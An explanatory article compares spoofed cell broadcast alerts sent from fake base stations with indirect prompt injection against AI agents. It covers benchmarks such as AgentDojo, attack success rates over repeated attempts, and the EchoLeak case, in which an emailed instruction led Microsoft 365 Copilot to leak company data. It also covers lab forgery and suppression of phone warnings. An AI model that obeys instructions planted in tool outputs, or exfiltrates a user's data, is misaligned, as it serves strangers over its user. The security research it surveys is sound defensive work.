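# What spoofed phone alerts can and cannot teach about AI agents that obey tool outputs

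## How a phone alert and a tool output reach their recipients

Cell broadcast sends a message from mobile masts to every compatible phone in an area. Governments use it for public warnings about severe weather, wildfires and missing children because it reaches people nearby without requiring them to sign up. A phone that receives a warning sounds an alarm and displays the text.

AI agents also act on text that comes from outside. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a web search or an email program, and acting on what they return. Any text a tool returns, such as a web page, an email, a file or a database record, is a tool output.

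A phone displays correctly formatted alerts that arrive over the broadcast channel, and an agent works from what its tools return. Both therefore raise the question of what happens when a system accepts whatever arrives by a certain route and other people can use that route.

Decades ago, telephone networks carried control commands on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could control the switch by whistling the right tone into the handset. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how AT&T eventually redesigned the switch. Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, put commands on a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. The essay compares the old weakness to prompt injection, in which text from an outside party gets a model to follow that party's instructions.

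### From the alerting authority to the phone

An alerting authority is a body authorized to issue public warnings. The United States has thousands of them, at federal, state, Tribal, territorial and local level, according to *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator. To become one, a public body applies to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national gateway for alerts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) describes what happens after FEMA approves the application.

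When a county emergency office wants to warn residents of a wildfire, an official writes the alert in FEMA-approved software, marks the area it concerns and submits it to the federal gateway. The gateway authenticates the sender and checks that the message follows the Common Alerting Protocol, an international format that lets radio stations, television channels and phone networks all accept the same alert. It then passes the alert to whichever of these the official chose. Phone alerts go next to the mobile operators, who take part voluntarily. The Code of Federal Regulations requires each operator's own gateway to authenticate its interactions with the federal one and to validate the integrity of the message.

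*This is Your President Speaking* (Lee et al., 2019) describes how an alert travels through the operator's network. The operator's gateway passes it to a cell broadcast centre, which works out which masts cover the area. The core network forwards the message to those masts. The masts wake idle phones and broadcast the text, and every phone in range receives it, including those of people just passing through.

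An alert's text can be up to 360 characters long. Operators must cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, with exceptions for older networks and handsets. Some operators repeat the broadcast to reach people who arrive late. In 2021, AT&T told the FCC that it repeated alerts every 60 seconds, and Verizon said it repeated them once, a minute after the first transmission. Phone owners can turn off most kinds of alert, but not the national one.

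Before an alert reaches the mast, the federal gateway checks the identity of the alerting authority, and the operator's gateway checks that of the federal gateway. The FCC's rules also give the phone duties, such as supporting accurate geographic targeting and suppressing duplicates, but these concern where and how often an alert appears. The last hop, from mast to phone, goes over the air. Lee and colleagues used a fake base station, a transmitter that imitates a mobile operator's mast, to make phones display false alerts in a shielded laboratory set-up. They add that public warning systems in most countries, including those in Europe and South Korea, share the architecture of the American one.

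### From the user's request to the agent's next action

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a dental appointment in the calendar at the time the surgery has offered by email. Before the conversation starts, the developer of the agent has given the model a list of tools, with a description of what each one does and the form a request to it must take. The model cannot run any of them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the loop that follows:

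1. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools, and outputs a structured request of its own, here the name of the email-search tool and some search terms.
2. The developer's software runs the search and collects the result, here the text of the surgery's email.
3. The software sends the model the whole conversation again, with the model's tool request and the email added at the end.
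4. The model outputs either a further tool request, here to create a calendar entry, or a final answer to the user.

The loop repeats as long as the model keeps requesting tools. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the loop. Several searches can then happen before the developer's application receives anything, so the model may act on a page before anyone has had a chance to look at it.

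A model's context is all the text it reads at once. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) that current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions with other data in a single input. In the dental example, the surgery's email and the user's request are in the same context, and the model chooses its next action based on all of it.

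The input does carry labels. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, every message has a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The application assigns the role, so the model cannot change it. A tool output arrives as a new message with the tool role. Anthropic's interface instead places the output in a marked block inside a user message. Both labels show that the text came from a tool, but they don't identify who wrote the email that the tool fetched. The writer could be anyone who knows the user's address.

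Prompt injection is "indirect" when an outsider's instructions reach the model in a tool output, so the attacker needs no access to the AI system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter only wants the CV assessed, but the model may treat the hidden line as an instruction.

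With an agent, the consequences can go beyond a bad score because the model's output triggers tool calls. In what CAISI calls agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent is likely to take in, and the agent carries out a different and possibly harmful task. CAISI has measured how often this works in simulated offices and bank accounts. OpenAI warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to reverse.

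### Who sent it, may they order it, and is it true?

The word "trust" can cover several different worries. Authentication means establishing who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. The email about the appointment has the surgery's name at the top, but anyone can write that name. Authenticating the email means establishing that the surgery sent it and that the time it gives is the time the surgery wrote.

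Authorisation means establishing that the sender is entitled to cause a particular action. OpenAI gives the example of a shop's customer-service assistant that the developer has told not to give free shipping. The assistant may adapt its style to a customer's written preferences, but must ignore anything in them that would change the substance of what it does. The customer's preferences ask for a certain thank-you line at the end of every reply and for any shipping discount the customer requests. The correct response adds the thank-you line and refuses the free shipping. Both requests come in the same text from a customer whose identity is not in doubt, but the customer is entitled only to the thank-you line.

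In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions the model should give weight to, such as developers and users. The model should consider the interests of third parties in a conversation but not take orders from them. OpenAI similarly gives tool outputs no authority by default, so its models should treat any instructions in them as information.

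That default has a common exception. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature to a program normally expects it to follow the project's README file, which explains to programmers how the project works. The file reaches the assistant as a tool output, but OpenAI treats the user's request as implicitly giving the file some authority. So an agent cannot disregard every instruction in tool outputs and has to work out which ones the user would want it to follow.

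Whether a message is true is a separate question from who sent it and whether they were entitled to. On 13 January 2018, a real alerting authority, entitled to send warnings, sent a false warning of an incoming missile to phones in Hawaii. Lee and colleagues attribute the alert to human error, and the panic it caused spread throughout the state. Conversely, an anonymous web page with no authority over anyone can give the correct time of a train. To find out whether a message is true, the recipient needs corroboration, which means checking it against a source that the same attacker or error would not have affected.

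### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a code that a signer makes with a private key and others can check with the matching public key. The signer keeps the private key secret, but anybody may have the public one. The US standards institute's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (NIST, 2023) sets out the approved methods. In most of them, the signer's software first runs the message through a hash function, which reduces text of any length to a short, fixed-length digest. It then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The recipient gets the message and the signature, recalculates the digest from the message, and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If someone has changed a word, the digest will be different and the test will fail. The public key cannot be used to make signatures, so an outsider who has it still cannot sign a new message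 in the owner's name.

The test shows that the holder of a certain private key signed the message, but it does not by itself show who that holder is. As NIST remarks, anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it. The recipient therefore needs assurance that the public key belongs to the person named. This usually comes from a certificate, which links a public key to its owner and is signed by a trusted body called a certification authority. The owner must also keep the private key secret, because anyone who copies it can produce signatures that pass the test.

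A signature therefore solves the authentication problem if both conditions hold. Parts of the American warning system already use signatures. According to the Congressional Research Service, alerting authorities sign each alert on the feed that FEMA provides for internet services.

### Four points of comparison

Whether a remedy that works for phones also works for agents depends partly on how similar the two are in who can send them messages. FEMA decides who may submit alerts to the national gateway, but someone nearby with a suitable transmitter can also send alerts directly to phones. An agent may read email from strangers and web pages that anyone can publish.

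A phone shows an alert to a person, who decides whether to run, call a neighbour or look out of the window. When a tool returns text to an agent, the text is added to the model's context and the model generates the next action from it, often without a person reading it first.

Phone alerts and tool outputs also differ in how many legitimate senders they have. The United States has thousands of alerting authorities, but FEMA has approved each of them, and their alerts to phones all go through one federal gateway. An agent may properly read text from anyone who corresponds with its user and from the author of any web page that might help with the task, and no agency keeps a list of these people.

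Finally, wrongly refusing a message can have different consequences in the two cases. A phone that withholds a genuine wildfire warning because a check failed may leave its owner in the path of the fire. A coding assistant that wrongly ignores a README file may write code that does not fit the project, and one that stops to ask about it takes up some of the user's time.

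## Why phones display warnings without checking the sender

A flood warning has to reach everyone in the flood's path, including people whose phones have no normal connection to a network. Such phones may have no SIM card (the chip that identifies a subscriber to an operator), have lost their own operator's signal, or belong to tourists. Mobile standards require warnings to reach these phones, so phones display warnings before checking which network sent them.

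### Reaching phones that have not registered

3GPP, an international partnership, writes the technical standards for mobile networks, and its European member ETSI publishes them. Under ETSI's *Public Warning System (PWS) requirements* (2026), a phone without normal service must be able to receive and display warnings, subject to national regulations. A visitor's phone must be able to receive them from the local network. The text must be able to appear immediately, without the owner touching the phone, and the phone does not have to confirm that it arrived.

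A phone and its operator normally check each other's identity when the phone registers with the network, using secret keys that the SIM card and the operator both hold. But before it can register, the phone has to find a mast and read its broadcasts about the network and how to join it. Lee and colleagues explain that these broadcasts have no cryptographic protection because phones need them before any keys for the connection exist. Warnings travel in the same type of broadcast. A phone without a SIM card cannot complete registration, so any warning it shows comes from a network it has not checked. A digital signature could let a phone check a warning without registering, but the phone would need the right public key for whichever country it was in.

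Phones that have already registered are exposed too. An idle phone (one not exchanging data) keeps reading broadcasts from nearby masts so that it can switch to a stronger signal, and one of those masts may be a fake base station. Most phones are idle at any moment, and a phone typically becomes idle after about ten seconds without activity.

Some warnings also leave very little time to check the sender. Operators that provide earthquake alerts may have to get the first notice to phones within four seconds of receiving it, even when the network is congested. The notice is only a few bytes long so it can travel quickly, which leaves little room for proof of who sent it.

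3GPP knew about the risk of forgery when it wrote the standards. Its 2012 draft study of warning security, *TR 33.869*, listed protection against false warnings as a requirement, subject to regulators' policies. Under the draft, any authentication method also had to cope with overload and key distribution errors, to protect genuine and potentially lifesaving messages. The 2026 standard instead requires networks to protect against false warnings only where national or regional regulations require it. Elsewhere, "there shall be no protection against false Warning Notifications", and phones must accept all warnings for display. Lee and colleagues learned from 3GPP that the lack of authentication was deliberate, to give genuine alerts the widest possible coverage.

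The protection clauses do not cover phones that are roaming internationally, so a country that orders its operators to protect warnings may still leave tourists unprotected. If a phone's home operator knows that warnings on the visited network have been compromised, and regulations allow it, the operator can use a SIM card setting to make the phone ignore warnings abroad. The setting might not distinguish between foreign networks, so it could also block genuine warnings in the next country the owner visits.

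### What forged alerts did in the laboratory

Three research groups have tested forged alerts on ordinary phones, the first on 4G and the other two on 5G. All three worked in controlled conditions to avoid sending false alerts to the public.

Lee and colleagues tested nine phone models from five manufacturers in 2019, and all nine displayed the forged alert. Alerts appeared whether a phone had registered successfully, had failed to register or had no SIM card, although only the registered phone had any assurance that the network was genuine. A phone that fails to register with a fake base station tries five times before looking elsewhere. The attempts took about 42 seconds, and the phone accepted alerts throughout.

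The study's best-known figure, a 90% success rate in a 50,000-seat stadium, is an estimate. Lee and colleagues measured in the laboratory how often phones displayed a forged alert as the fake signal became stronger relative to the real one. They then measured a real mast's signal around a university football stadium and simulated how strong the real and fake signals would be in each block of seats. In the simulation, the attack covered 49,300 seats, and a phone in one of them had a 90% chance of showing the alert. With one phone per seat, about 44,000 phones would show it.

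That calculation assumes that every phone is idle. A phone in active use must lose its connection to the genuine mast before it will accept a false alert, so a crowd busy sending messages and videos would be harder to reach. For a campus building of 16,859 square metres, the same study estimated that a single fake base station could reach idle phones with 90% success across 4,435 square metres, but phones in active use across only 2,955. These estimates combine signal measurements from the building with success rates from the laboratory, since nobody sent an alert in the building itself.

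5G brought some security improvements, but Bitsikas and Pöpper (2022), in *You have been warned*, found that its warnings could still be forged. All five phones they tested, each from a different manufacturer, displayed forged alerts. When the fake base station kept rejecting the phone's attempts to register, the phone remained exposed for at most 43 seconds. An attacker who relayed the phone's traffic to the real network could hold it for longer, because the phone would seem to have a working connection. Bitsikas and Pöpper could not build the full relay with their commercial equipment, so they tested a simplified version in the laboratory, with a second copy of part of the network answering the phone. In that test, exposure lasted at least 55 seconds.

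The same study showed that an attacker could also stop real warnings from arriving. A phone attached to a fake base station does not receive broadcasts from the genuine masts, and some phones stayed cut off afterwards until somebody restarted them or switched airplane mode on and off. Another method made the genuine masts look unavailable, and it worked for as long as the attacker kept transmitting and the phone stayed in range. Suppression succeeded on all five phones and could also block emergency calls. Because phones do not acknowledge warnings, the operator might believe it had delivered them. Checking the sender would not help the owner of a phone that never received the warning.

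The most recent of the three studies, *From Spoofing to Trust* (Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou, 2026), tested newer devices and looked more closely at what happens after an alert appears on the screen. It used four phones and a tablet, most of them running Android 16 or iOS 26. All five displayed the forged alert before trying to connect to the fake base station. Lee and colleagues had already reported the problem to standards bodies, US agencies, operators and phone manufacturers in January 2019.

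The devices also displayed the alert when the fake base station did not pose as their own operator, but only if their own operator had no signal. The alert took longer to appear in this case. The devices behave this way because alerts are required to reach people who are away from their usual network.

On all the devices, web links in a forged alert were clickable. Phone numbers opened the dialler and email addresses opened the email program. If the device was locked, tapping a link brought up an unlock prompt, and once the device was unlocked, the link opened without confirmation. Abou Hasna and colleagues point out that a person could tap a link by accident while trying to unlock the phone. They also copied a real Saudi test alert, in Arabic and English, and added a link, producing a forgery that looked very much like the original.

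Links in warnings have legitimate uses, such as leading people to a map or further instructions. But the international standard advises against them unless regional regulations require them, because a whole city tapping the same link could overload the network. The American version of the system permits links and requires phones to let people open them.

Abou Hasna and colleagues put HTML and JavaScript, the code used in web pages, into alerts, but the devices did not run it. So in these tests, the text of a forged alert could not take control of the device. It could still frighten the owner or link to a fraudulent website, though the owner would have to tap the link. None of the three studies tested how people would respond.

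### Fake base stations in real crime

Criminals do use fake base stations, mostly to send fraudulent text messages. Police call the devices "SMS blasters". A typical message claims to come from a bank or a public body and links to a website that steals passwords or card details. Operators normally filter out many such messages, but a fake base station delivers them straight to the phone. Report Fraud explains in *Man jailed for role in “SMS Blaster” fraud operation* that this bypasses safeguards against malicious sender names and harmful links.

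The largest of the recent cases was in Canada. Toronto police began investigating a suspected SMS blaster in November 2025 and arrested three men the following spring, as Fanfair reports in *Unprecedented SMS Blaster Arrests*. The men face 44 charges. Police believe tens of thousands of phones connected to the equipment, which travelled around the area in vehicles. They also counted more than 13 million disruptions in which a phone could not connect properly to a genuine mast and its user might not have been able to call emergency services.

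Similar cases have appeared in Asia and Europe:

- In Singapore, a court jailed a man who drove around for up to 12 hours a day in October and November 2025. His equipment sent more than 10,500 messages designed to steal WhatsApp login details, according to AsiaOne's *'SMS blaster' in car sent over 10,500 phishing messages* (2026).
- In Jakarta, police arrested five people over a car that drove slowly back and forth beside a metro line. The group aimed to send 20,000 messages a day, according to Commsrisk's *SMS Blaster Car Drove Slowly Back and Forth Along Jakarta Metro Route* (2026).
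- In Hungary, police detained a man over messages that posed as police notices about traffic offences, as described in Telecompaper's *Hungarian authorities arrest SMS phishing fraudster*. Nine people lost a total of about 4.8 million forints, according to Herczeg (2026), in *Egy kínai férfi mozgó autóból küldözhetett adathalász sms-eket Magyarországon*.

These cases show that criminals can obtain fake base stations and run them for weeks or months in busy cities, but they are not evidence of forged warnings. A phone has to connect to the fake base station to receive a fraudulent text, which then appears among the owner's other messages. The Swiss government's cyber security centre (NCSC) says in *Week 36* that SMS blasters exploit a weakness in 2G, an outdated mobile standard. A forged warning uses the emergency channel, which needs no connection, and the laboratory studies produced such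 warnings on 4G and 5G.

The best evidence of forged warnings outside the laboratory comes from the Philippines, where several people received an emergency alert in 2021 that appeared to promote a presidential candidate. The country's disaster council had not sent it. An official at the telecoms regulator said it had "most probably" come from illegal portable cell sites, but the investigation was still under way, according to ABS-CBN News' *NTC probes pro Bongbong Marcos text alert*.

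More campaign messages appeared before the May 2025 elections. On 3 April, residents of Masbate province reported an emergency alert urging them to vote for certain local candidates. Officials asked two operators, Globe and Smart, and both denied sending any such alert. Cabalza (2025) reported in *OCD, Comelec hit alert system misuse* that it was unclear whether the messages were true cell broadcasts or only looked like them.

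The regulator's engineers had tested SMS blasters that police had seized from online sellers, and found that some could send messages by cell broadcast or by "flash SMS", a kind of text message that appears directly on the screen. According to the Daily Tribune's *NTC warns vs fake campaign broadcast messages* (2025), the regulator said the campaign messages had come through this feature. This is good evidence that people used fake base stations to imitate emergency alerts, but it does not show how many of the messages used cell broadcast, the real warning channel, because the regulator's explanation also covers flash SMS.

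The regulator told the public to ignore such messages unless they were legitimate alerts from the disaster council or the weather bureau. To follow this advice, people would have to check who sent an alert, but their phones don't do this and they have no simple way to do it themselves.

### When is an unverified alert worth showing?

Whether phones should display alerts they cannot verify depends on how likely the alerts are to be true and how much harm each kind of mistake causes. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is true, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed warning. For simplicity, suppose a correct decision causes no harm.

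If the phone shows the alert, there is a cost only when the alert is false. The expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If the phone withholds the alert, there is a cost only when it is true, and the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general rule for decisions of this kind, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The phone should therefore show the alert when:

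(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), and so:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the phone should show any alert that is more likely true than false. If a missed warning is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so the phone should show an alert even if there is a 98% chance that it is false. The figure of 99 is only an example, but *M* might be much larger than *F* because a missed tornado warning can kill people, while a false one may only frighten most people for a few minutes.

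The formula also helps explain why engineers worried about errors in any authentication system. Suppose that one alert in 1,000 is a forgery and that phones check signatures. Every forgery fails the check, but so does one genuine alert in 100, because some phones have an out-of-date key. Out of 1,000 alerts, about 11 will fail, and ten of those will be genuine. An alert that fails the check is therefore still about 91% likely to be genuine, so a phone with a 1% threshold should show it. Withholding failed alerts would make sense only if fewer than about one genuine alert in 100,000 failed the check.

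The same reasoning favours withholding warnings in countries that have no warning system. ETSI's *Study on security aspects of Public Warning System (PWS)* (2016) notes that phones accept warnings by default even in these countries. A warning that arrives over cell broadcast there has almost no chance of being genuine, so *p* is close to zero, and showing it exposes people to false alarms with hardly any benefit. But the phone would need reliable, up-to-date information about which countries have a system, and a mistake would hide real warnings.

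### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each alert separately, but a false alarm can affect how people respond to the next one. After the Masbate messages, the Philippine Office of Civil Defense (2025) warned that fake alerts "may lead to complacency during real crises". The head of the election commission feared that people would mistake a real disaster alert for another fake. These are concerns rather than measurements, but they describe a risk the formula omits.

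One way to account for lost trust is to add it to the harm from a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm does nine times as much harm by leading people to ignore later warnings as it does on the day. The total harm is then ten times *F*. If *M* is still 99 times *F*, the threshold rises from 1% to 10/109, or about 9%. Lost trust also makes a true warning less useful, because it protects only the people who act on it. If half of them ignore it, showing the alert prevents only half of the harm. This alone roughly doubles the threshold, from 1% to 2%.

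The harm from a false or missed alert also varies. A false alarm may do little harm to a person at home but cause a crush in a crowded stadium. If a forged alert links to a fraudulent website, people may also lose money there. Missing an earthquake warning may be far worse than missing a notice about road closures. A single threshold for all alerts is therefore too cautious in some situations and too permissive in others.

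Attackers can also change *p*. During an attack on a stadium, almost every alert received there is false, even though almost every alert in the country as a whole may be true. A phone that relies on the national average will show the forgeries. If phones display everything, an attacker can also repeat the alert as often as he likes. Abou Hasna and colleagues found that repeated forged alerts made phones sound and vibrate again and again, which was highly disruptive.

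Finally, a phone could label an alert as unverified instead of hiding it or showing it as genuine, as Abou Hasna and colleagues propose for alerts that only one mast is broadcasting. Some people would ignore a labelled alert that turned out to be true, but more would miss it if the phone hid it. The phone could also wait for a check to finish before sounding the alarm. A ten-second delay would matter little for a missing child alert, but it could use up all the time that an earthquake warning gives people to take cover.

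## Why agents follow instructions they find in tool outputs

A phone displays a forged warning because it does not check who sent the warning. An agent could know who wrote every email in an inbox and still be at risk of following an instruction in one of them, because the emails are in the same context as the user's request.

### How a sentence in an email becomes an instruction

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's three unread emails. A colleague has moved a meeting to Thursday, the landlord wants to send a plumber, and a garden centre has sent its newsletter. The newsletter contains a request, near the bottom, for AI assistants to mention the tulip sale first. The agent's summary opens with the tulip sale.

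A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the three emails all go into one sequence. The labels that mark the emails as tool output are tokens too.

From this sequence, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

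The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, runs the model again, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The calculation has no separate input for commands and no step that checks who wrote a token before it affects the result.

The agent cannot summarise the emails unless their text affects its output. The user wants the word "Thursday" in the colleague's message to change what the summary says about the meeting, but does not want the garden centre's text to determine the order. Both affect the output through the same calculation, so a developer who wants to block only the garden centre's influence needs a reliable way to tell them apart.

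Training makes models especially responsive to text that looks like an instruction. A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. Its developer then trains it to be a helpful assistant, which largely means carrying out requests. After that, a sentence worded as a request, like the garden centre's, makes the model more likely to carry it out. Developers also train models to rank instructions by where they come from (the instruction hierarchy), so a good current model would probably leave the tulips at the end. But this training only makes the model less likely to obey such text, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

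The model produces its tool requests in the same way, one token at a time. If the newsletter had contained an instruction to send the garden centre a copy of the landlord's email, and the agent had a tool for sending mail, the model might have output a request to send it. Unless the developer has added other checks, the software runs any correctly formatted request, and the format is the same whether the user or the garden centre prompted it.

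### From demonstrations to a standard test

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could inject prompts without typing into the AI system. Greshake and colleagues built a mock search engine on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and planted instructions in the text it retrieved. In one demonstration, an instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article led the model to pick up further instructions from another search. In another, the planted text spoiled the search results. They also misled a model that reads images, in what they believed was the first visual prompt injection.

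Demonstrations like these show that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) gave researchers a way to measure this with a test they could repeat on different models. It has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the test as more than 900 pairings of a user's request with an attacker's goal. The agent works in one of four simulated settings: an office with email, a calendar and file storage; a bank; a travel booking service; or the team chat program Slack. For example, the user might ask the agent to summarize unread emails and forward the summary to the team leader, while the attacker wants it to send calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text naturally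 would, such as in the body of an email, surrounded by realistic content.

When the agent finishes, a program inspects the simulated world to see whether the email was sent or the money was moved. This is more reliable than asking another AI model to judge the conversation. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to test whether the agent can carry it out. Without that test, a model too weak to operate the bank's tools would look secure.

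A test of defences must also measure whether the agent still does its job, since an agent that refuses to open any email is safe from injected emails but useless. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a second model that checks each action before the agent takes it, and records both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes the user's task.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that the attacks in AgentDojo were relatively simple. AgentDyn, a 2026 successor that *StepGuard* also uses, is harder in other ways too. Its tasks in shopping, software development and daily life are longer, and some of the instructions from third parties are helpful. An agent that ignores every instruction in a tool output could do well on a test where all such instructions are malicious, but on AgentDyn it would also ignore the helpful ones, just as it would ignore the instructions in a real project's README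 file.

### How often attacks succeed in late 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models did so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement. The company used self-play, in which a system improves by competing against other models or copies of itself, to train a model called GPT-Red to find new attacks.

In results published that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios for browser agents, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with the previous model, Opus 4.8.

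The true success rate can be above zero even when the score is zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Even a random sample might not reflect the success rate of real attacks, because attackers do not choose situations at random.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the new model's abilities and safety tests, reports that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

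In OpenAI's tests, attacks that arrive through tools (indirect injection) succeed more often than attacks that arrive in the chat (direct injection). According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), the company reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, or roughly one failure in 10,000 attacks and one in 35. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model, GPT-5.6. The indirect figure matters more for agents because they spend much of their time reading text from outside.

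### One attempt or a hundred

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates for Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives them for the model's successor, Opus 4.6, at 1 and 200 attempts, and a later VentureBeat article covers single attempts on Opus 4.8. For multiple attempts, the success rate in the table is the chance that at least one succeeds.

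| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5 | Same | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5 | Same | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, without safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer's screen, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
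| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer's screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, without safeguards | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Same, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

The figures for Opus 4.5 also show that nobody can work out the risk of many attempts from the risk of one. Suppose every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, whatever had happened before. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would then be:

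1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ

The formula gives 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others, so an attack that hasn't worked within a few attempts may still fail after a hundred. The average user is therefore at less risk than the formula suggests, but an attacker who finds a weak situation will succeed much more often than the 4.7% average.

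The number of attempts a real attacker gets depends on the product. Sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing, but failed attempts can leave traces. David C advises developers to log tool calls and watch for failures, since an attacker will probably need to refine an attack before it works.

Whether an agent follows injected instructions also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen. Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable in a browser than in coding, and VentureBeat's headline figure for the browser was 31% before safeguards. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) makes a similar point in its title, and ran AgentDojo on 13 models from six providers to test whether comparisons between models hold when test conditions change.

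Even within one setting, two attack success rates may come from different attackers. A single attempt by the adaptive tool used against Opus 4.8 in coding succeeded more often than 15 attempts in Gray Swan's general test. The success rate in coding rose from zero for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for Opus 4.8, but the newer model was not necessarily weaker, because the attacks may have become stronger. The drop from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is better evidence of progress, since both models faced the same test with the same number of attempts.

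### What outside testers found

Developers benefit when their models test well, so tests by outsiders are a useful check. The largest was a public competition run by Gray Swan (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It was not fully independent of the developers, because its organisers designed it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as the British and American government institutes that test AI.

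*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which attackers tried to hijack an AI agent without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model was vulnerable to at least some of them. The competition took place before Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol were released, so it did not test them.

*FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, tests newer models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It checks whether an attacker can steal data or tamper with systems during these tasks. PromptArmor reports higher attack success rates against leading models from every provider than other tests have achieved. It also says its test is the only one known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

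PromptArmor has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but one successful attack shows that a model is not immune, even if it had a perfect score on every earlier test. Long tasks may also be a harder test because the agent reads more outside text and takes more actions, though the comparison between benchmarks does not show that this is the cause.

### EchoLeak: a stranger's email and a company's data

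Deployed products have had this weakness too. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs documented a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can use an employee's email and other company data. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

*EchoLeak* (2025) explains the attack of the same name. The attacker, an outsider with no access to the company's Copilot and no inside help, only had to send an employee an email containing instructions. If Copilot later processed that email while helping the employee, it could retrieve internal data and leak it to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

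The attack succeeded despite several existing defences. One component looked for injection attempts, a filter removed some links from Copilot's answers, and browser settings restricted which websites its interface could load content from.

The cause was the same as in the tulip example. The stranger's email entered the same context as the employee's request, and the model acted on both with the employee's access to company data. The attacker only had to influence an assistant that could already read the company's files.

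### Why the fix for databases does not carry over

Programmers have met a similar problem with databases. Many websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A library's website, for example, may take the title a reader types into a search box and put it in a command that finds matching books. If the program pastes the text in unchanged, an attacker can type text that the database treats as part of the command. This attack, called SQL injection, can let the attacker copy or change the whole database.

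The remedy is a parameterised query. The program gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the reader's text separately to fill the gap. Because the command is already fixed, the database can only treat whatever the reader typed as a title to look for. Telephone companies solved the whistling problem in a similar way, by moving control signals to a separate channel.

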